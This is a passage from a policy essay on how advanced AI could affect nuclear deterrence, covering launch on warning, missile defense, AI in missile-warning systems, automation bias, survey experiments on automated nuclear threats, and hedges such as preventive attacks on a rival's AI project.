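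A leader could try to order a launch before he was hit, or give officers launch authority in advance. Delegation would save time but, as Winter-Levy warns, increase the risk of an accidental or unauthorized launch. A reserve command post that can survive and act later, like the one in the Soviet Perimeter system, deals more directly with the possible loss of the leader. British submarines carry a sealed letter for the same reason. The captain opens it if he concludes that an attack has destroyed the country, and it may contain the prime minister's instructions to retaliate.

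Killing the leaders also has a drawback for the attacker. Pimpale points out that it removes the people who could surrender, which a government might choose to do if it had lost most of its weapons but few of its cities.

### Intercepting what escapes

Missile defense is the part of the scenario that depends most on AI. Pimpale estimates that the United States has 44 interceptors against intercontinental missiles, each with a 55 percent chance of success. If it fired one at each incoming missile, it could expect to stop about 24. Defending against hundreds of missiles would require the huge and much cheaper systems in his scenario.

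In this case the launch chain works, but interceptors stop the missiles. Launching early helps because it sends more missiles at once. Orbiting interceptors are spread around the Earth, so only a small share are near any one missile field at a given moment. Suppose one in a thousand can reach a rising missile in time, so that 100 out of 100,000 interceptors are in range. If the defender launches 400 missiles at once, at least 300 get past them. If it waits and only 40 survive the attack, the interceptors could stop all 40. But if one in a hundred were in range, there would be 1,000 interceptors for 400 missiles, and launching early might not get any through.

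Whether a state can afford such a missile defense system depends on how much its interceptors cost compared with the missiles they must stop. Pimpale gives the example of a $1 million missile and a $10 million interceptor, and supposes that AI cuts the interceptor's price a hundredfold, to $100,000. The tenfold saving he predicts elsewhere would only make the two prices equal, and the attacker might have to fire several interceptors at each retaliating missile and at decoys too. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that current American proposals could cost about $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's missiles, but certainly not Russia's. A state facing a near-perfect missile defense could also use other delivery systems, such as Poseidon, a long-range nuclear torpedo that Russia is developing.

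### Why deterrence may hold

Whether launch on warning would work matters less if the defender's submarines and mobile launchers survive. Winter-Levy and Lalwani think enough of them probably will unless AI advances extremely fast.

Submarines are hard to find partly because seawater blocks almost all radio and radar waves. Low-frequency sound travels far but becomes distorted and mixed with other noise, and submarines are getting quieter while the oceans get louder. The satellites Pimpale describes would look for indirect signs instead. Radar can sometimes detect the wake a moving submarine leaves on the surface, and lasers might detect a submarine within 200 meters of the surface if there are no clouds. Submarines could respond by diving deeper or slowing down.

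The attacker also has to find nearly all of the country's submarines at sea, because a single one could carry as many as 200 warheads, according to Winter-Levy. If ten are at sea and the attacker has an independent 95 percent chance of locating each, the chance of locating all ten is only about 60 percent.

Many countermeasures are cheap and don't need advanced AI. States can build decoys, play recordings of submarine noise underwater, and hang nets over the roads that mobile launchers use. According to Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, argues that AI may make deception more effective and so help preserve deterrence.

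Both sides of the debate cite Tom Stefanick, who studied new ways of detecting submarines and expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years. Pimpale concedes that Stefanick may be right when the two sides have similar technology, but argues that a large AI lead would be different. Pimpale thinks an attacker could field new satellites in a year or two, while a new class of submarine would take at least five to seven years even with excellent AI. This is his best argument, but it applies less to decoys and nets, which a defender could deploy much sooner than a new submarine.

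Winter-Levy and Lalwani also stress that nobody can rehearse a disarming strike. A president would have to fire hundreds or thousands of nuclear weapons while relying on an AI system to have located every enemy weapon, and he could not test beforehand whether it had. Lieber and Press are less confident that uncertainty restrains leaders. In their reply to Wirtz and the other critics, they point to the enormous gambles that governments took in both world wars. They add that during the Berlin crisis of 1961, President Kennedy asked his military chiefs whether the United States could still disarm the Soviet Union without suffering retaliation, though he did not attack. Some strategists also think that losing two cities is very different from losing 20, so even an imperfect strike might seem worthwhile.

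The case for continued deterrence is stronger if the attacker has to build things such as satellites, interceptors and underwater drones, because rivals can see them and respond. It is weaker if the attacker only needs better AI to extract more from the intelligence it already collects. Winter-Levy acknowledges that a rival might not notice such a change, and that very fast AI progress could create dangerous periods before other states adapted.

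### Where an early launch still helps

Launch on warning would be most useful in the fairly narrow case where the attacker has found the defender's submarines and mobile launchers but must still destroy most of the silos with missiles that take half an hour to arrive. The missiles in those silos would then be the defender's main means of retaliation, and launching them early could save them from destruction. It could also get more missiles past a limited missile defense.

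Launch on warning would do little for a state whose silos were within reach of accurate missiles from nearby submarines, or whose leaders or warning links failed in the first few minutes. Those dangers existed before advanced AI. Trying to launch even sooner would leave less time to catch a false alarm. The posture might also encourage an attacker to exploit these weaknesses. If slow missiles would hit only empty silos, an attacker determined to strike has more reason to invest in weapons that arrive in ten minutes.

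## AI inside missile warning systems

The defender could also use AI, and software that raised fewer false alarms or caught them faster would weaken the main objection to launch on warning. As Agahi (2026) explains in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, American warning systems already detect and track possible launches semi-automatically, and officers then interpret the results. Older software follows rules that programmers wrote, while machine learning, the kind of AI now under discussion, finds patterns in examples. Its reliability therefore depends heavily on which examples exist.

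### Where AI could enter the chain

| Stage | What AI could do | Examples to learn from |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting a launch | Tell a missile's plume from sunlight or other heat | Many test launches, space launches and harmless events |
| Combining sensors | Match satellite, radar and intelligence data | Many harmless events, no attacks |
| Checking for faults | Find readings that suggest broken equipment | Past breakdowns, but few of any one kind |
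| Briefing the leader | Summarize the evidence and the options | Exercises only |

Most of the publicly known projects are American. Agahi reports that in 2024 the defense company Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force to reduce false missile tracks by judging from an object's speed, shape and altitude whether it was a missile. *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, a call for proposals from the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit with a September 2026 deadline, specifies software that would combine radar, satellite imagery, video and classified intelligence into one picture of space and missile threats within five seconds, and ideally two. Each alert would include a confidence score and a record of its data sources, and could go to an analyst or directly into an automated system.

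*Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) presents the project as a tool for missile defense, where a mistake might waste an interceptor. The same threat picture could later reach officers who advise on nuclear retaliation, and an error there could start a war. According to *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026), putting AI into nuclear operations is for now "clearly taking a back seat" to planning, intelligence analysis and office work, although the Pentagon is using AI to help protect nuclear command networks from hackers.

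Less is known about China. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which sought AI for nuclear decisions. That is reassuring about launch orders but is weak evidence about warning systems, since Chinese researchers have published work on merging data from several sensors.

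### The case for faster warning

Austin Long, a nuclear specialist at MIT who used to work for the Joint Staff, makes the most direct case for using AI in missile warning in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026). He argues that AI is good at rapidly combining different kinds of data, and that the United States has long records of past missile launches to compare with a new signal. He accepts that AI could cause a false alarm, but thinks the risk is "likely modest" compared with that of the present semi-automated system.

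AI can save time only in assessment, because it cannot slow a missile or let a radar see over the horizon. In the earlier example, a president had eight minutes between radar confirmation and the last useful launch order, and officers used five of them for assessment. If software cut those five minutes to one, the president would have seven minutes to decide instead of three. Horowitz (2026) writes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that a leader with more time can reason deliberately instead of relying on a snap judgment.

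Faster assessment could also stop false alarms from reaching the leader. In the earlier example of a 30-day crisis, officers had eight minutes to resolve each alarm and took two on average, which left about a 24 percent chance of missing the deadline at least once. If AI cut the average to one minute, the chance would fall to about 0.5 percent.

That is a large improvement for a small saving in time, but it requires AI to speed up the hardest cases too. Only about 2 percent of alarms in this example last longer than eight minutes, and they are probably the strangest ones. Software that instantly dismissed familiar alarms and left the strange ones to officers would shorten the average alarm without reducing the danger much.

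A government might also use the minutes AI saves to launch sooner rather than to deliberate longer. If a nearby submarine fired missiles, a leader might have to order a launch by minute three, which looks impossible if officers need several minutes to assess the warning. Software that produced an assessment in five seconds could make such a launch seem possible. The leader would then act on satellite data alone, with less time than before. At a February 2026 meeting that the Federation of American Scientists convened, one panelist argued that delay can calm a crisis because it leaves time for diplomacy.

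### Learning to recognize an attack that has never happened

Satellites have recorded many real launches, so a program can learn what a rocket looks like. But nobody has recorded a nuclear missile attack, so a program can't learn from experience how an attack differs from a test, a research rocket or a fault. Long and Horowitz seem to disagree about whether AI would have enough data to learn from, but each is right about one of these tasks. Long's point that there are extensive records applies to the first, and Horowitz's point that developers would have to train warning software on simulated data applies to the second.

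An impressive test score is easy to misread. A program that always answered "no attack" would have been right on every day of the missile age but useless. Testers have to simulate attacks to find out whether software can detect them. A score of 99.9 percent on those simulations shows that the software recognizes the kinds of attack its designers imagined, but a real enemy would have good reason to attack in a way they had not anticipated.

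Simulated training data could even make warning systems more prone to an old error, mistaking test data for an attack. A program that had learned about attacks only from simulations might rate test data like those on NORAD's displays in November 1979 as more likely to be an attack than anything else it had processed, because they would closely match its training data.

Testers can measure false alarms better than missed attacks, but they need a lot of data. Suppose software must judge 1,500 harmless events a year, roughly the number of routine conferences NORAD held in 1979, and may raise only one false alarm a decade. Its error rate can then be no higher than 1 in 15,000. To establish this with 95 percent confidence, testers would need about 45,000 independent events without a single mistake, or 30 years of data at that rate.

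Even this would show only that the software works on events like those in the test. The alignment that caused the Soviet alarm of 1983 was so unusual that the satellites' earlier records might have contained no example of it for a program to learn from. Horowitz warns that algorithms can make unpredictable errors in situations their training did not cover.

New equipment also creates unfamiliar inputs. Albon (2026) reports in *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites* that the United States has retired the last two satellites of an old warning constellation as it prepares to field a new system. Developers can train software for new sensors on old records, but those sensors may respond differently to the same cloud or plume.

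The confidence scores that the Pentagon wants have the same weakness. A forecaster's "90 percent chance of rain" is trustworthy if it rains on about nine in ten of the days given that forecast. Checking a "90 percent chance of attack" the same way would require many occasions on which the software gave that figure, with real attacks on most of them. Without such a record, the score has no proven connection to how often an attack is real.

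### Errors that spread across sensors

Software that interprets both satellite and radar data could undermine dual phenomenology even when the sensors work perfectly. If radar tracks always follow satellite detections in the simulated attacks used to train it, the software may learn to classify faint radar returns as missiles whenever a satellite has raised an alarm. The radar would then appear to confirm the satellite warning, even though that warning had influenced how the software interpreted the radar data.

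Giving each sensor its own program would help, but two programs trained on the same simulated attacks could still make the same mistakes. In the earlier calculation, even occasional shared errors cut the chance that a confirmed alarm was real from 78.5 to 3.5 percent on an ordinary day.

Long suggests adding intelligence about an enemy's nuclear readiness and submarine patrols to the assessment. This is reasonable, since an attack is more likely when the enemy is preparing for one. But a single combined score could hide how little of it came from the sensors, which would repeat the flaw in NORAD's old practice of counting intelligence as equal to a sensor.

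An enemy or a third party might also try to deceive the software. Horowitz lists hacking, false signals and tampering with the training data as possible methods. AI Frontiers considers the difficulty of making AI resist manipulated inputs one of the main technical barriers to trusting it with nuclear decisions. A deceiver could try to hide an attack or fake one, and making the software less sensitive to guard against fakes may make a real attack easier to hide.

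The Pentagon's requirement that each alert show the source of its data is useful. Officers would also need to see the sensor data directly, alongside any AI assessment, as they did when they identified the false alarms of 1979 and 1980.

AI is probably safest when officers use it to look for reasons to doubt a warning. Agahi describes software that would search sensor readings for signs of malfunction. If officers could use its findings only to lower their confidence in an attack, its mistakes might delay retaliation but would be less likely to start a war. That delay is less dangerous for a state with submarines at sea than for one that depends on its silos. However, officers may treat "no fault found" as confirmation that the attack is real.

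### When people trust the machine too much

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer when one's own judgment would have been better. Horowitz describes research by the psychologist Linda Skitka and two colleagues, in which people given a very reliable but imperfect computer aid for a monitoring task did worse than people without one. Those with the aid missed events that it failed to point out, and followed its advice even when it contradicted their training and other completely accurate indicators.

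Military systems have produced similar errors. In 2003, crews of Patriot air defense missiles fired on friendly forces after trusting the system's identification of targets too much. Agahi also cites the February 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, which killed more than 150 people, as an example of the danger of relying on AI assessments without properly verifying the underlying intelligence.

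A more accurate warning system could be more dangerous if people trusted it enough. Suppose a leader would launch on 1 in 100 serious false alarms, and such alarms come once a decade. The chance of a mistaken launch is then 1 in 1,000 a year. If AI cuts these alarms to one a century and the leader's behavior stays the same, the chance falls to 1 in 10,000. But if the leader comes to trust the system because of its good record, and would now launch on 1 in 5 false alarms, the chance rises to 1 in 500, twice what it was without AI.

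It would be reasonable for officers to trust a more accurate warning system somewhat more, because its alarms are more likely to be real, but it is hard to know how much more. Petrov doubted his computer partly because he knew the system was new and made mistakes. An officer whose software had been right for 20 years would not have that reason to doubt it.

Horowitz expects the danger to change over time. People tend to overestimate a new technology at first, then lose confidence after it disappoints them, even as it improves. Their expectations match what it can do only later. While confidence is low, officers might ignore software that has correctly identified a false alarm. He thinks training can help, and his research with Lauren Kahn found that people with little knowledge of AI were more likely to trust it too much. He also suggests that slightly too little trust might be good in missile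 warning.

That advice is sensible, but the model does not predict when users of warning software will learn how reliable it is. People learn to judge a calculator or a navigation app by checking many of its answers. Warning officers can learn how well software dismisses harmless events, but they may never learn how it behaves in an attack.

### Experiments on automated threats

Some governments might want more automation because it leaves people less room to hesitate. An enemy who doubts that a leader would fire within minutes might believe that a computer would. Schwartz and Horowitz tested a version of this idea in three preregistered experiments. They surveyed 800 members of the British public in September 2023, about 1,060 more in February 2024, and 117 members of Parliament that October.

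All participants read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. In the first version, President Putin vaguely warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his troops. They then read a version in which he explicitly threatened to respond with at least one nuclear weapon. Some members of the public read that Putin kept control of the decision to launch, and the rest read that an AI system would launch automatically if Russian sensors detected NATO missiles or aircraft. The members of Parliament read both, in random order.

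In the first experiment, simply making the threat explicit raised the share of people who thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon from 35 to 56 percent and reduced support for defying the threat from 54 to 45 percent. Automation added to these effects, but much less clearly among politicians.

| Effect of automating the explicit threat | Public, first experiment | Members of Parliament |
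|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance that Russia would carry it out | 12 points higher | No significant difference |
| Willingness to defy it | 20% strongly opposed defiance, against 11% without automation | Support for defiance 9 points lower |
| Estimated chance of accidental nuclear use | 13 points higher | No significant difference |

The second experiment was a harder test because it left out the statement that a computer would make the final decision. Automation still made the threat more believable, but it no longer had a statistically significant effect on people's willingness to defy the threat.

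The most puzzling finding is that automation made the politicians more willing to back down, even though it did not make them think a nuclear attack was more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have felt less sure of their estimates, since nobody can bargain with a computer, or may have expected voters to forgive a retreat from such an unusual threat.

Fear of accidents might discourage a government from automating its weapons, but it might also lead an opponent to back down. The politicians put the chance of accidental use at 28 percent with automation and 26 percent without it, a difference too small to mean much. Schwartz and Horowitz think the politicians may have trusted military testing more than the public did. These answers don't measure how often an automated system would fail.

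In a later article, *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) call the effects "meaningful but modest" and advise NATO countries against automating nuclear launch. They also point out that although participants were told that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was switched on, a real government would struggle to prove this without revealing its software, and could easily bluff.

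Schwartz and Horowitz's experiments give little support to automating launch on warning. The researchers leave automated early warning to future research, and the politicians in their experiments found the automated threat no more believable than the ordinary one. Of the participants, the politicians were most like the military planners and leaders a state has to convince to deter a disarming strike.

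### What human control requires

Governments have mostly responded to these worries by promising to keep people in charge. The Biden administration's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review committed to keeping a "human in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France made a similar commitment with the United States that year. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The American defense act for 2025 also calls for a human in the loop. Horowitz names these four countries as examples of states that have made such statements, but does not name Russia or the other four nuclear-armed states.

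The 2022 promise is broader than the agreement with China because the word "informing" extends it to the evidence as well as the order to launch. But it requires only that a person take part, and does not specify how much time that person must have or whether they must see anything besides the software's conclusion.

Analysts disagree about how much the promises restrain governments. AI Frontiers argues that no political leader, democratic or authoritarian, would hand the most important decision of his life to AI, which is why Biden and Xi could agree so easily. Long is less sure, and can imagine a leader who fears a disarming strike and distrusts both his generals and his possible successors turning to AI to guarantee retaliation. Horowitz likewise expects states that doubt their second-strike capability to take the greatest risks. Still, even a frightened government may resist the temptation,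 as the Soviet Union did with its proposed automatic launch mode.

Scharre and Depp call the agreement with China a valuable first step. Arms-control groups focus more on what it leaves out. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for agreements that turn the broad principle into operational safeguards. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* questions what human control means when leaders depend on AI assessments, or when AI has shortened a crisis so much that leaders need AI to keep up.

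A president might have three minutes to decide whether to launch and a single AI summary to rely on. Only he could order the launch, which would satisfy governments' promises of human control. But he would have no time to question the officers who watch the sensors and nothing to check the summary against. If the software also recommended responses, it would influence both what he believed and what he considered doing. Slovic and Lin (2026) warn in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that AI could also overwhelm leaders with information, so a longer briefing would not solve the problem by itself.

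Governments could test whether human control works in practice. The Federation of American Scientists recommends evaluating the people and the AI together under realistic conditions. In an exercise, testers could show officers false attacks that the software had endorsed and count how many they rejected. Human judgment would cut the danger from such errors tenfold if officers rejected nine in ten, but would add no protection if they rejected none, whatever the official procedure required. The test would work only if the officers believed that the warning might be real, which is hard to arrange safely.

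The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants every nuclear-armed country to conduct fail-safe reviews, which are regular, independent examinations of how its nuclear systems might allow accidental, mistaken or unauthorized use. Earlier reviewers could assume that equipment would mostly behave as designed and that engineers could test it adequately. The group thinks AI may make both assumptions false. A review would still be well suited to finding the kind of fault that caused the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, because reviewers could trace how data travel from each sensor to the screen and check that officers can bypass the AI.

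Reviews are more practical than a treaty in one respect, since a government can start one alone and keep the results secret. But if the results are secret, other countries cannot tell whether the review was thorough. Software also changes faster than silos or radars, and a program retrained since its last review may make different mistakes. The Federation of American Scientists recommends new tests and fresh approval before a support tool takes on a more sensitive role. Retrained warning software should have to pass the same checks before officers rely on it.

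## Launch on warning, survivable forces or an attack on the rival's AI project

A government that feared a disarming strike might have to choose a defense long before anyone could show that AI had made warning more reliable. Suppose a state has a few hundred nuclear weapons, and its intelligence service expects a rival's lead in AI to make a disarming strike possible in about four years, though it could be wrong. The government could plan to launch on warning, build more submarines and mobile missiles, harden its command system or negotiate limits. It could also sabotage or bomb the rival's AI project while it still can.

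Sabotaging or bombing the rival's AI project would be a preventive attack, one meant to stop a rival from gaining a future advantage. A state would attack because it expects to be at the rival's mercy once the project succeeds. Launch on warning might remove that motive, because a state confident that it could still retaliate could let the project go ahead.

### When leaders choose to attack early

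In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash (2025) examined whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can match or exceed people across a broad range of tasks, could tempt states into preventive war. They judged the probability of such a war low in absolute terms.

The framework, which Clark (2025) quotes in issue 430 of the AI research newsletter *Import AI*, has four variables: the expected shift in power, how well a preventive attack would work, what the attacker would lose by it, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. The danger of a preventive attack is greatest when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting benefit for whoever develops it first.

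Launch on warning would mainly affect the expected shift in power, because a rival that pulled far ahead in AI could still face retaliation. It would not make data centers harder to destroy, and it would not fully settle whether conflict is inevitable. Burdette and Demelash count excessive demands from a stronger rival as conflict, and a state might expect such demands even if its missiles were safe.

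They also found that a state is more likely to start a preventive war to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. In the more likely case, the leading state attacks a rival that is catching up. A hedge adopted by the weaker state would not remove the leader's motive, although the prospect of nuclear retaliation might discourage a large attack. The argument that a hedge prevents preventive war therefore applies best to wars meant to stop a rival's monopoly, which are less likely.

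Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect states to act sooner and more often. They forecast that great powers will forcibly stop a rival from racing to superintelligence, through cyberattacks on its data centers or even missile strikes, and call the result mutual assured AI malfunction. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, breaks their forecast into three steps, using the example of China trying to stop an American project. He gives a 70 percent chance that China comes to expect near-total disempowerment, a 60 percent chance that it then delays American AI by at least six months, and a 60 percent chance that Washington backs down:

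0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.25

Multiplying the same numbers gives a 17 percent chance that China attacks and Washington does not back down (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4). If a credible means of retaliation halved the chance that China expects to be disempowered, this would fall to about 8 percent. Delaney's inputs are one researcher's guesses, but the calculation illustrates how a hedge could prevent a war without being used. He lists the difficulty of overcoming nuclear deterrence as a reason China might not expect disempowerment, but he also counts China as disempowered if it merely stops being a great power, which could happen with all its missiles intact.

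In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of essays by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, Karl Mueller of RAND argues that stability depends less on how close AGI is than on what leaders expect from it. A government could attack to stop a disarming strike that was never possible. It could also decide not to attack a real threat because it expected to copy the front-runner's AI and use it better. Clark points out that telling leaders how powerful AI might become could therefore make an attack more likely.

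Sabotage has practical problems too. Pimpale thinks it would work only early on, because once the lead is large the leader has already trained the AI it needs. But the evidence of danger is weakest early on. Delaney adds that no single event marks when an AI project becomes intolerable, so the leader could expand its project in steps too small to provoke a response.

Analysts also give opposite advice about protecting data centers. Burdette and Demelash recommend dispersing and hardening them so that an attack achieves less. Delaney suggests that anyone who wants the threat of sabotage to restrain the race should put data centers in remote places and leave them somewhat open to hackers, so that attacks kill fewer people and stay limited. Hardening seems wiser if the aim is to avoid war, but a rival that sees construction begin might attack before it is finished.

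### What the choices cost now

American budgets are the best public guide to what these choices cost. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO, 2025) estimated that the nuclear plans submitted in March 2024 would cost $946 billion from 2025 to 2034, or about $95 billion a year. Missile submarines account for $228 billion of this, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Will Cost Nearly $1 Trillion Over Next Decade* (2025). CBO's figure for command, control, communications and early warning is $154 billion, according to Breaking Defense.

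| Choice | Cost | Time to field | Reversibility | If the fear was unfounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launching early with existing sensors | A small addition to a warning and command budget ($154 billion over ten years in the US) | Short | Leaders can change the plan but cannot recall a missile | Years of needless risk from false alarms |
| More submarines and mobile missiles | $228 billion over ten years for the whole US submarine fleet | Five to seven years or more for a new submarine class | Slow; the state can retire them | Wasted money and perhaps an arms race |
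| Hardened command | Part of the same $154 billion | Years | Little reason to undo it | Still useful against older threats |
| Negotiated limits | Little money, but both sides give something up | Depends on the rival | Either side can withdraw | Slower progress in AI or weapons |
| Sabotage of the AI project | Low for a cyberattack, enormous if it starts a war | Short, but it must come early | None once the rival has traced it | Hostility or war over an imaginary danger |

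The submarine and command figures cover more than the cost of adding a hedge. Most of the submarine money goes to running the present fleet and building its replacements, which enter service from 2031. The $154 billion pays for communications and command posts as well as warning satellites and radars, so it is an upper limit on the cost of warning. A state that planned to ride out an attack would also need much of this equipment to get orders to its submarines. For the United States, the extra cost of being able to launch early is therefore a small part of the total.

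CBO's total is also too low because, as The Aviationist notes, it leaves out an 81 percent rise in the expected cost of Sentinel, the Minuteman III replacement. The Air Force has revised the design, but Aviation Week's *USAF Sentinel Design Matures And Tests Continue Ahead Of Key Decision* reported that new cost figures were not ready. CBO had already listed Sentinel, along with work on command and early-warning systems, among the main causes of rising costs.

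Sentinel also shows how slowly a rich country builds nuclear forces, even when it keeps the missiles in silos. The program involves replacing more than 600 facilities in five states (Scanlon, 2026, *Sentinel ICBM program hit by software delays, Minuteman extension risks*). The Air Force may also have to buy land for 120 new silos (Hadley, 2026, *Air Force May Buy Land for 120 New Sentinel ICBM Silos*). The first flight tests are planned for 2027 (Stassis, 2026, *Sentinel ICBM achieves vertical stacking ahead of 2027 initial flight testing*), and the missile should enter service in the early 2030s (Losey, 2026, *US Air Force sees early 2030s rollout for revamped Sentinel nuclear missile*). However, the program lost its development approval in a cost review and was waiting for a new decision by the end of 2026.

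A government with four years to prepare could not count on finishing a program like this. Smaller improvements to command are more realistic. Army Recognition's *U.S. Plans $2 Billion Underground Network for New LGM-35A Sentinel ICBM* (2026) describes a plan for hardened underground links between Sentinel sites. Two billion dollars is a lot for cable but less than 1 percent of the submarine budget, and the links would help whether a president launched early or waited.

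Negotiated limits could remove the most danger with the fewest drawbacks, but the rival has to agree. Pimpale suggests caps on satellites, interceptors or the computing power used for military research, but notes that a leading state has little reason to accept limits that benefit only the state trailing it. Delaney suggests China might offer to restrain its own AI in return. Both sides would still need to verify compliance. Caps on interceptors in orbit seem easier to check than limits on AI, whose military and civilian uses often look identical from outside.

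Launch on warning could give the leader a reason to negotiate, because the leader would be the target of a mistaken launch. This is a dangerous way to gain leverage, and it works only if the leader takes that risk seriously.

### Early launch is cheap for only a few states

The United States, Russia and China already have warning satellites, long-range radars and missiles in silos. To rely more on early launch, they would mainly need to change plans and train crews, although China has not finished its system and the condition of Russia's satellites is uncertain. Russia is probably the most likely of the three to want this hedge because, as Delaney points out, it cannot compete in AI as China can.

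Unlike Russia and China, the United States has no mobile land-based missiles. If AI made submarines easy to find, silo missiles would become much more important to American retaliation, and so would the option to launch them on warning.

Britain has all its nuclear weapons on submarines, and France has its on submarines and aircraft. Neither has silo missiles to save, so buying sensors for early launch would make little sense. India, Pakistan and North Korea have land-based missiles, but none is known to have a warning network as large as those of the three largest nuclear powers. India and Pakistan are so close that missiles could arrive within minutes, leaving little time to act on a warning even if they bought the sensors.

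A newcomer would have to build most of this from scratch. China has needed more than ten years to build a rudimentary system, and our imagined state has only four years. An ally could share its warning data, but the state would then depend on another government's sensors to decide whether to start a nuclear war.

### What an early launch would not solve

Launching early saves only the missiles that can leave quickly. Pimpale notes that silo missiles react fastest. Submarines in port and mobile launchers in their garages may need longer to get ready. If a state divided 300 warheads equally among silos, submarines and mobile launchers, and the rival could find all of them, a perfectly timed launch from the silos would save 100 warheads. That might be enough to deter the rival, unless it also had a good missile defense.

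A rival might also mistake the preparations for preparations to attack. In satellite pictures, missiles readied to escape a first strike look much like missiles about to carry one out. James Fearon, a political scientist writing in Kreps and colleagues' collection, doubts that better odds of success would lead a government to calmly plan a first strike. He worries more about an intense crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to strike. A state that readied its missiles only in a crisis, as China might, would add to that fear.

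A temporary measure can also become permanent. American officials called the launch-under-attack option an interim measure in the late 1970s, but it is still available and the missiles are still in silos. This does not prove that early launch delayed a better solution, since the United States kept building submarines and the main alternative for its land-based missiles was the costly MX shelter plan. A poorer state would be more tempted to keep relying on early launch. Mueller notes that governments pay most of the cost of protective measures in advance. Early launch involves little expense or harm unless something goes wrong.

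Even a perfect hedge against disarming strikes would leave a state that leads in AI with other ways to apply pressure. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) point out that American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because the stakes for Americans were too low to make a nuclear threat believable. A state with much better AI could win wars of this kind without attacking its rivals' nuclear arsenals. They argue that if the United States lost the AI race, it could still defend its own territory but could not credibly threaten nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea.

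Fearon compares conventional war to wrestling, where the stronger side usually wins, and a nuclear confrontation to an auction, where the outcome depends on how much risk each side will accept. North Korea has a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it very hard to invade. A nuclear state that fell behind in AI could therefore lose influence abroad and still refuse demands that threatened its survival. This supports the case for a hedge, because losing influence is a much weaker reason to start a war than expecting to be conquered.

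### Hedges more dangerous than launch on warning

Goldstein and Salib consider what governments might do if AGI seemed about to neutralize their nuclear weapons. A president who feared assassination by AI-guided drones could share launch authority with others. A state could also build a "dead hand" that launched its weapons automatically unless someone regularly sent a coded message. Or it could threaten to explode a hidden stockpile on its own territory and cause a nuclear winter, which no missile defense could prevent.

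They call these measures "extraordinarily dangerous" but think a government might adopt them if it feared domination enough. States without warning sensors may be the most tempted, because none of these measures needs a satellite.

The proposed automatic system, which would launch if an expected message failed to arrive, would be much riskier than the Soviet arrangement, which required people to confirm nuclear explosions before launching. If the system needed a message every six hours, 1,460 messages a year would have to get through. If each had a one-in-a-million chance of failing, the yearly risk of an accidental launch would be about 1 in 700. A storm, a software update or a coup could make several failures likely at once. Launch on warning at least requires a sign of attack and a decision by a person.

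Fearon mentions other measures, such as smuggling nuclear weapons into the rival's territory in advance. A less reckless suggestion he passes on is to put missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal or Lake Qinghai, where foreign submarine hunters could not easily follow. A lake is much smaller than an ocean, so this would help only if the main threat came from ships and underwater drones rather than satellites.

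### Riding out an AI breakthrough

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend that the United States prepare to withstand a rival's AI advances. Their strategy draws on developments that stabilized the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War. The country would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter new AI-enabled weapons as they appeared. Their goal is to avoid disaster whatever course AI takes and to keep as many options as possible open for later leaders, not to win the AI race or slow it down.

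Resilience has a clear advantage over preventive attack when nobody knows whether the fear is justified, because stronger communications and data centers are useful either way, while an attack makes sense only if the government is right about the danger. Michael Mazarr, also of RAND, likewise proposes resilience in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, but combines it with mutual restraint and assurances between rivals.

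Resilience is harder for a state that is already behind, because it would have to develop countermeasures against weapons that a more capable rival could improve faster and more cheaply. Pimpale makes the same objection to building a larger arsenal, since each new silo might cost the weaker state more than the rival pays to defeat it. Fearon is more optimistic because the attacker has to find and destroy nearly everything at once, while the defender needs only a few of its weapons to survive. His argument is stronger for cheap decoys and better communications than for a large fleet of new submarines, which might not be ready in time if the danger is only four years away.

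### Whether a dangerous hedge is better than war

Defenders of early launch can accept that the posture is dangerous and still argue that it is better than a certain war. The comparison is easier to judge with numbers. On a scale where nuclear war or conquest counts as a loss of 100, assume the following:

- If the fear is correct, the rival has a 40 percent chance of disarming and subduing the state. If the fear is unfounded, the chance is 4 percent.
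- Launch on warning halves that chance but adds a 1 percent yearly risk of a mistaken launch for four years.
- A preventive attack always stops the AI project but has a 30 percent chance of starting a nuclear war.

| Policy | Expected loss if the fear is correct | Expected loss if it is unfounded |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 40 | 4 |
| Launch on warning | About 24 | About 6 |
| Preventive attack | 30 | 30 |

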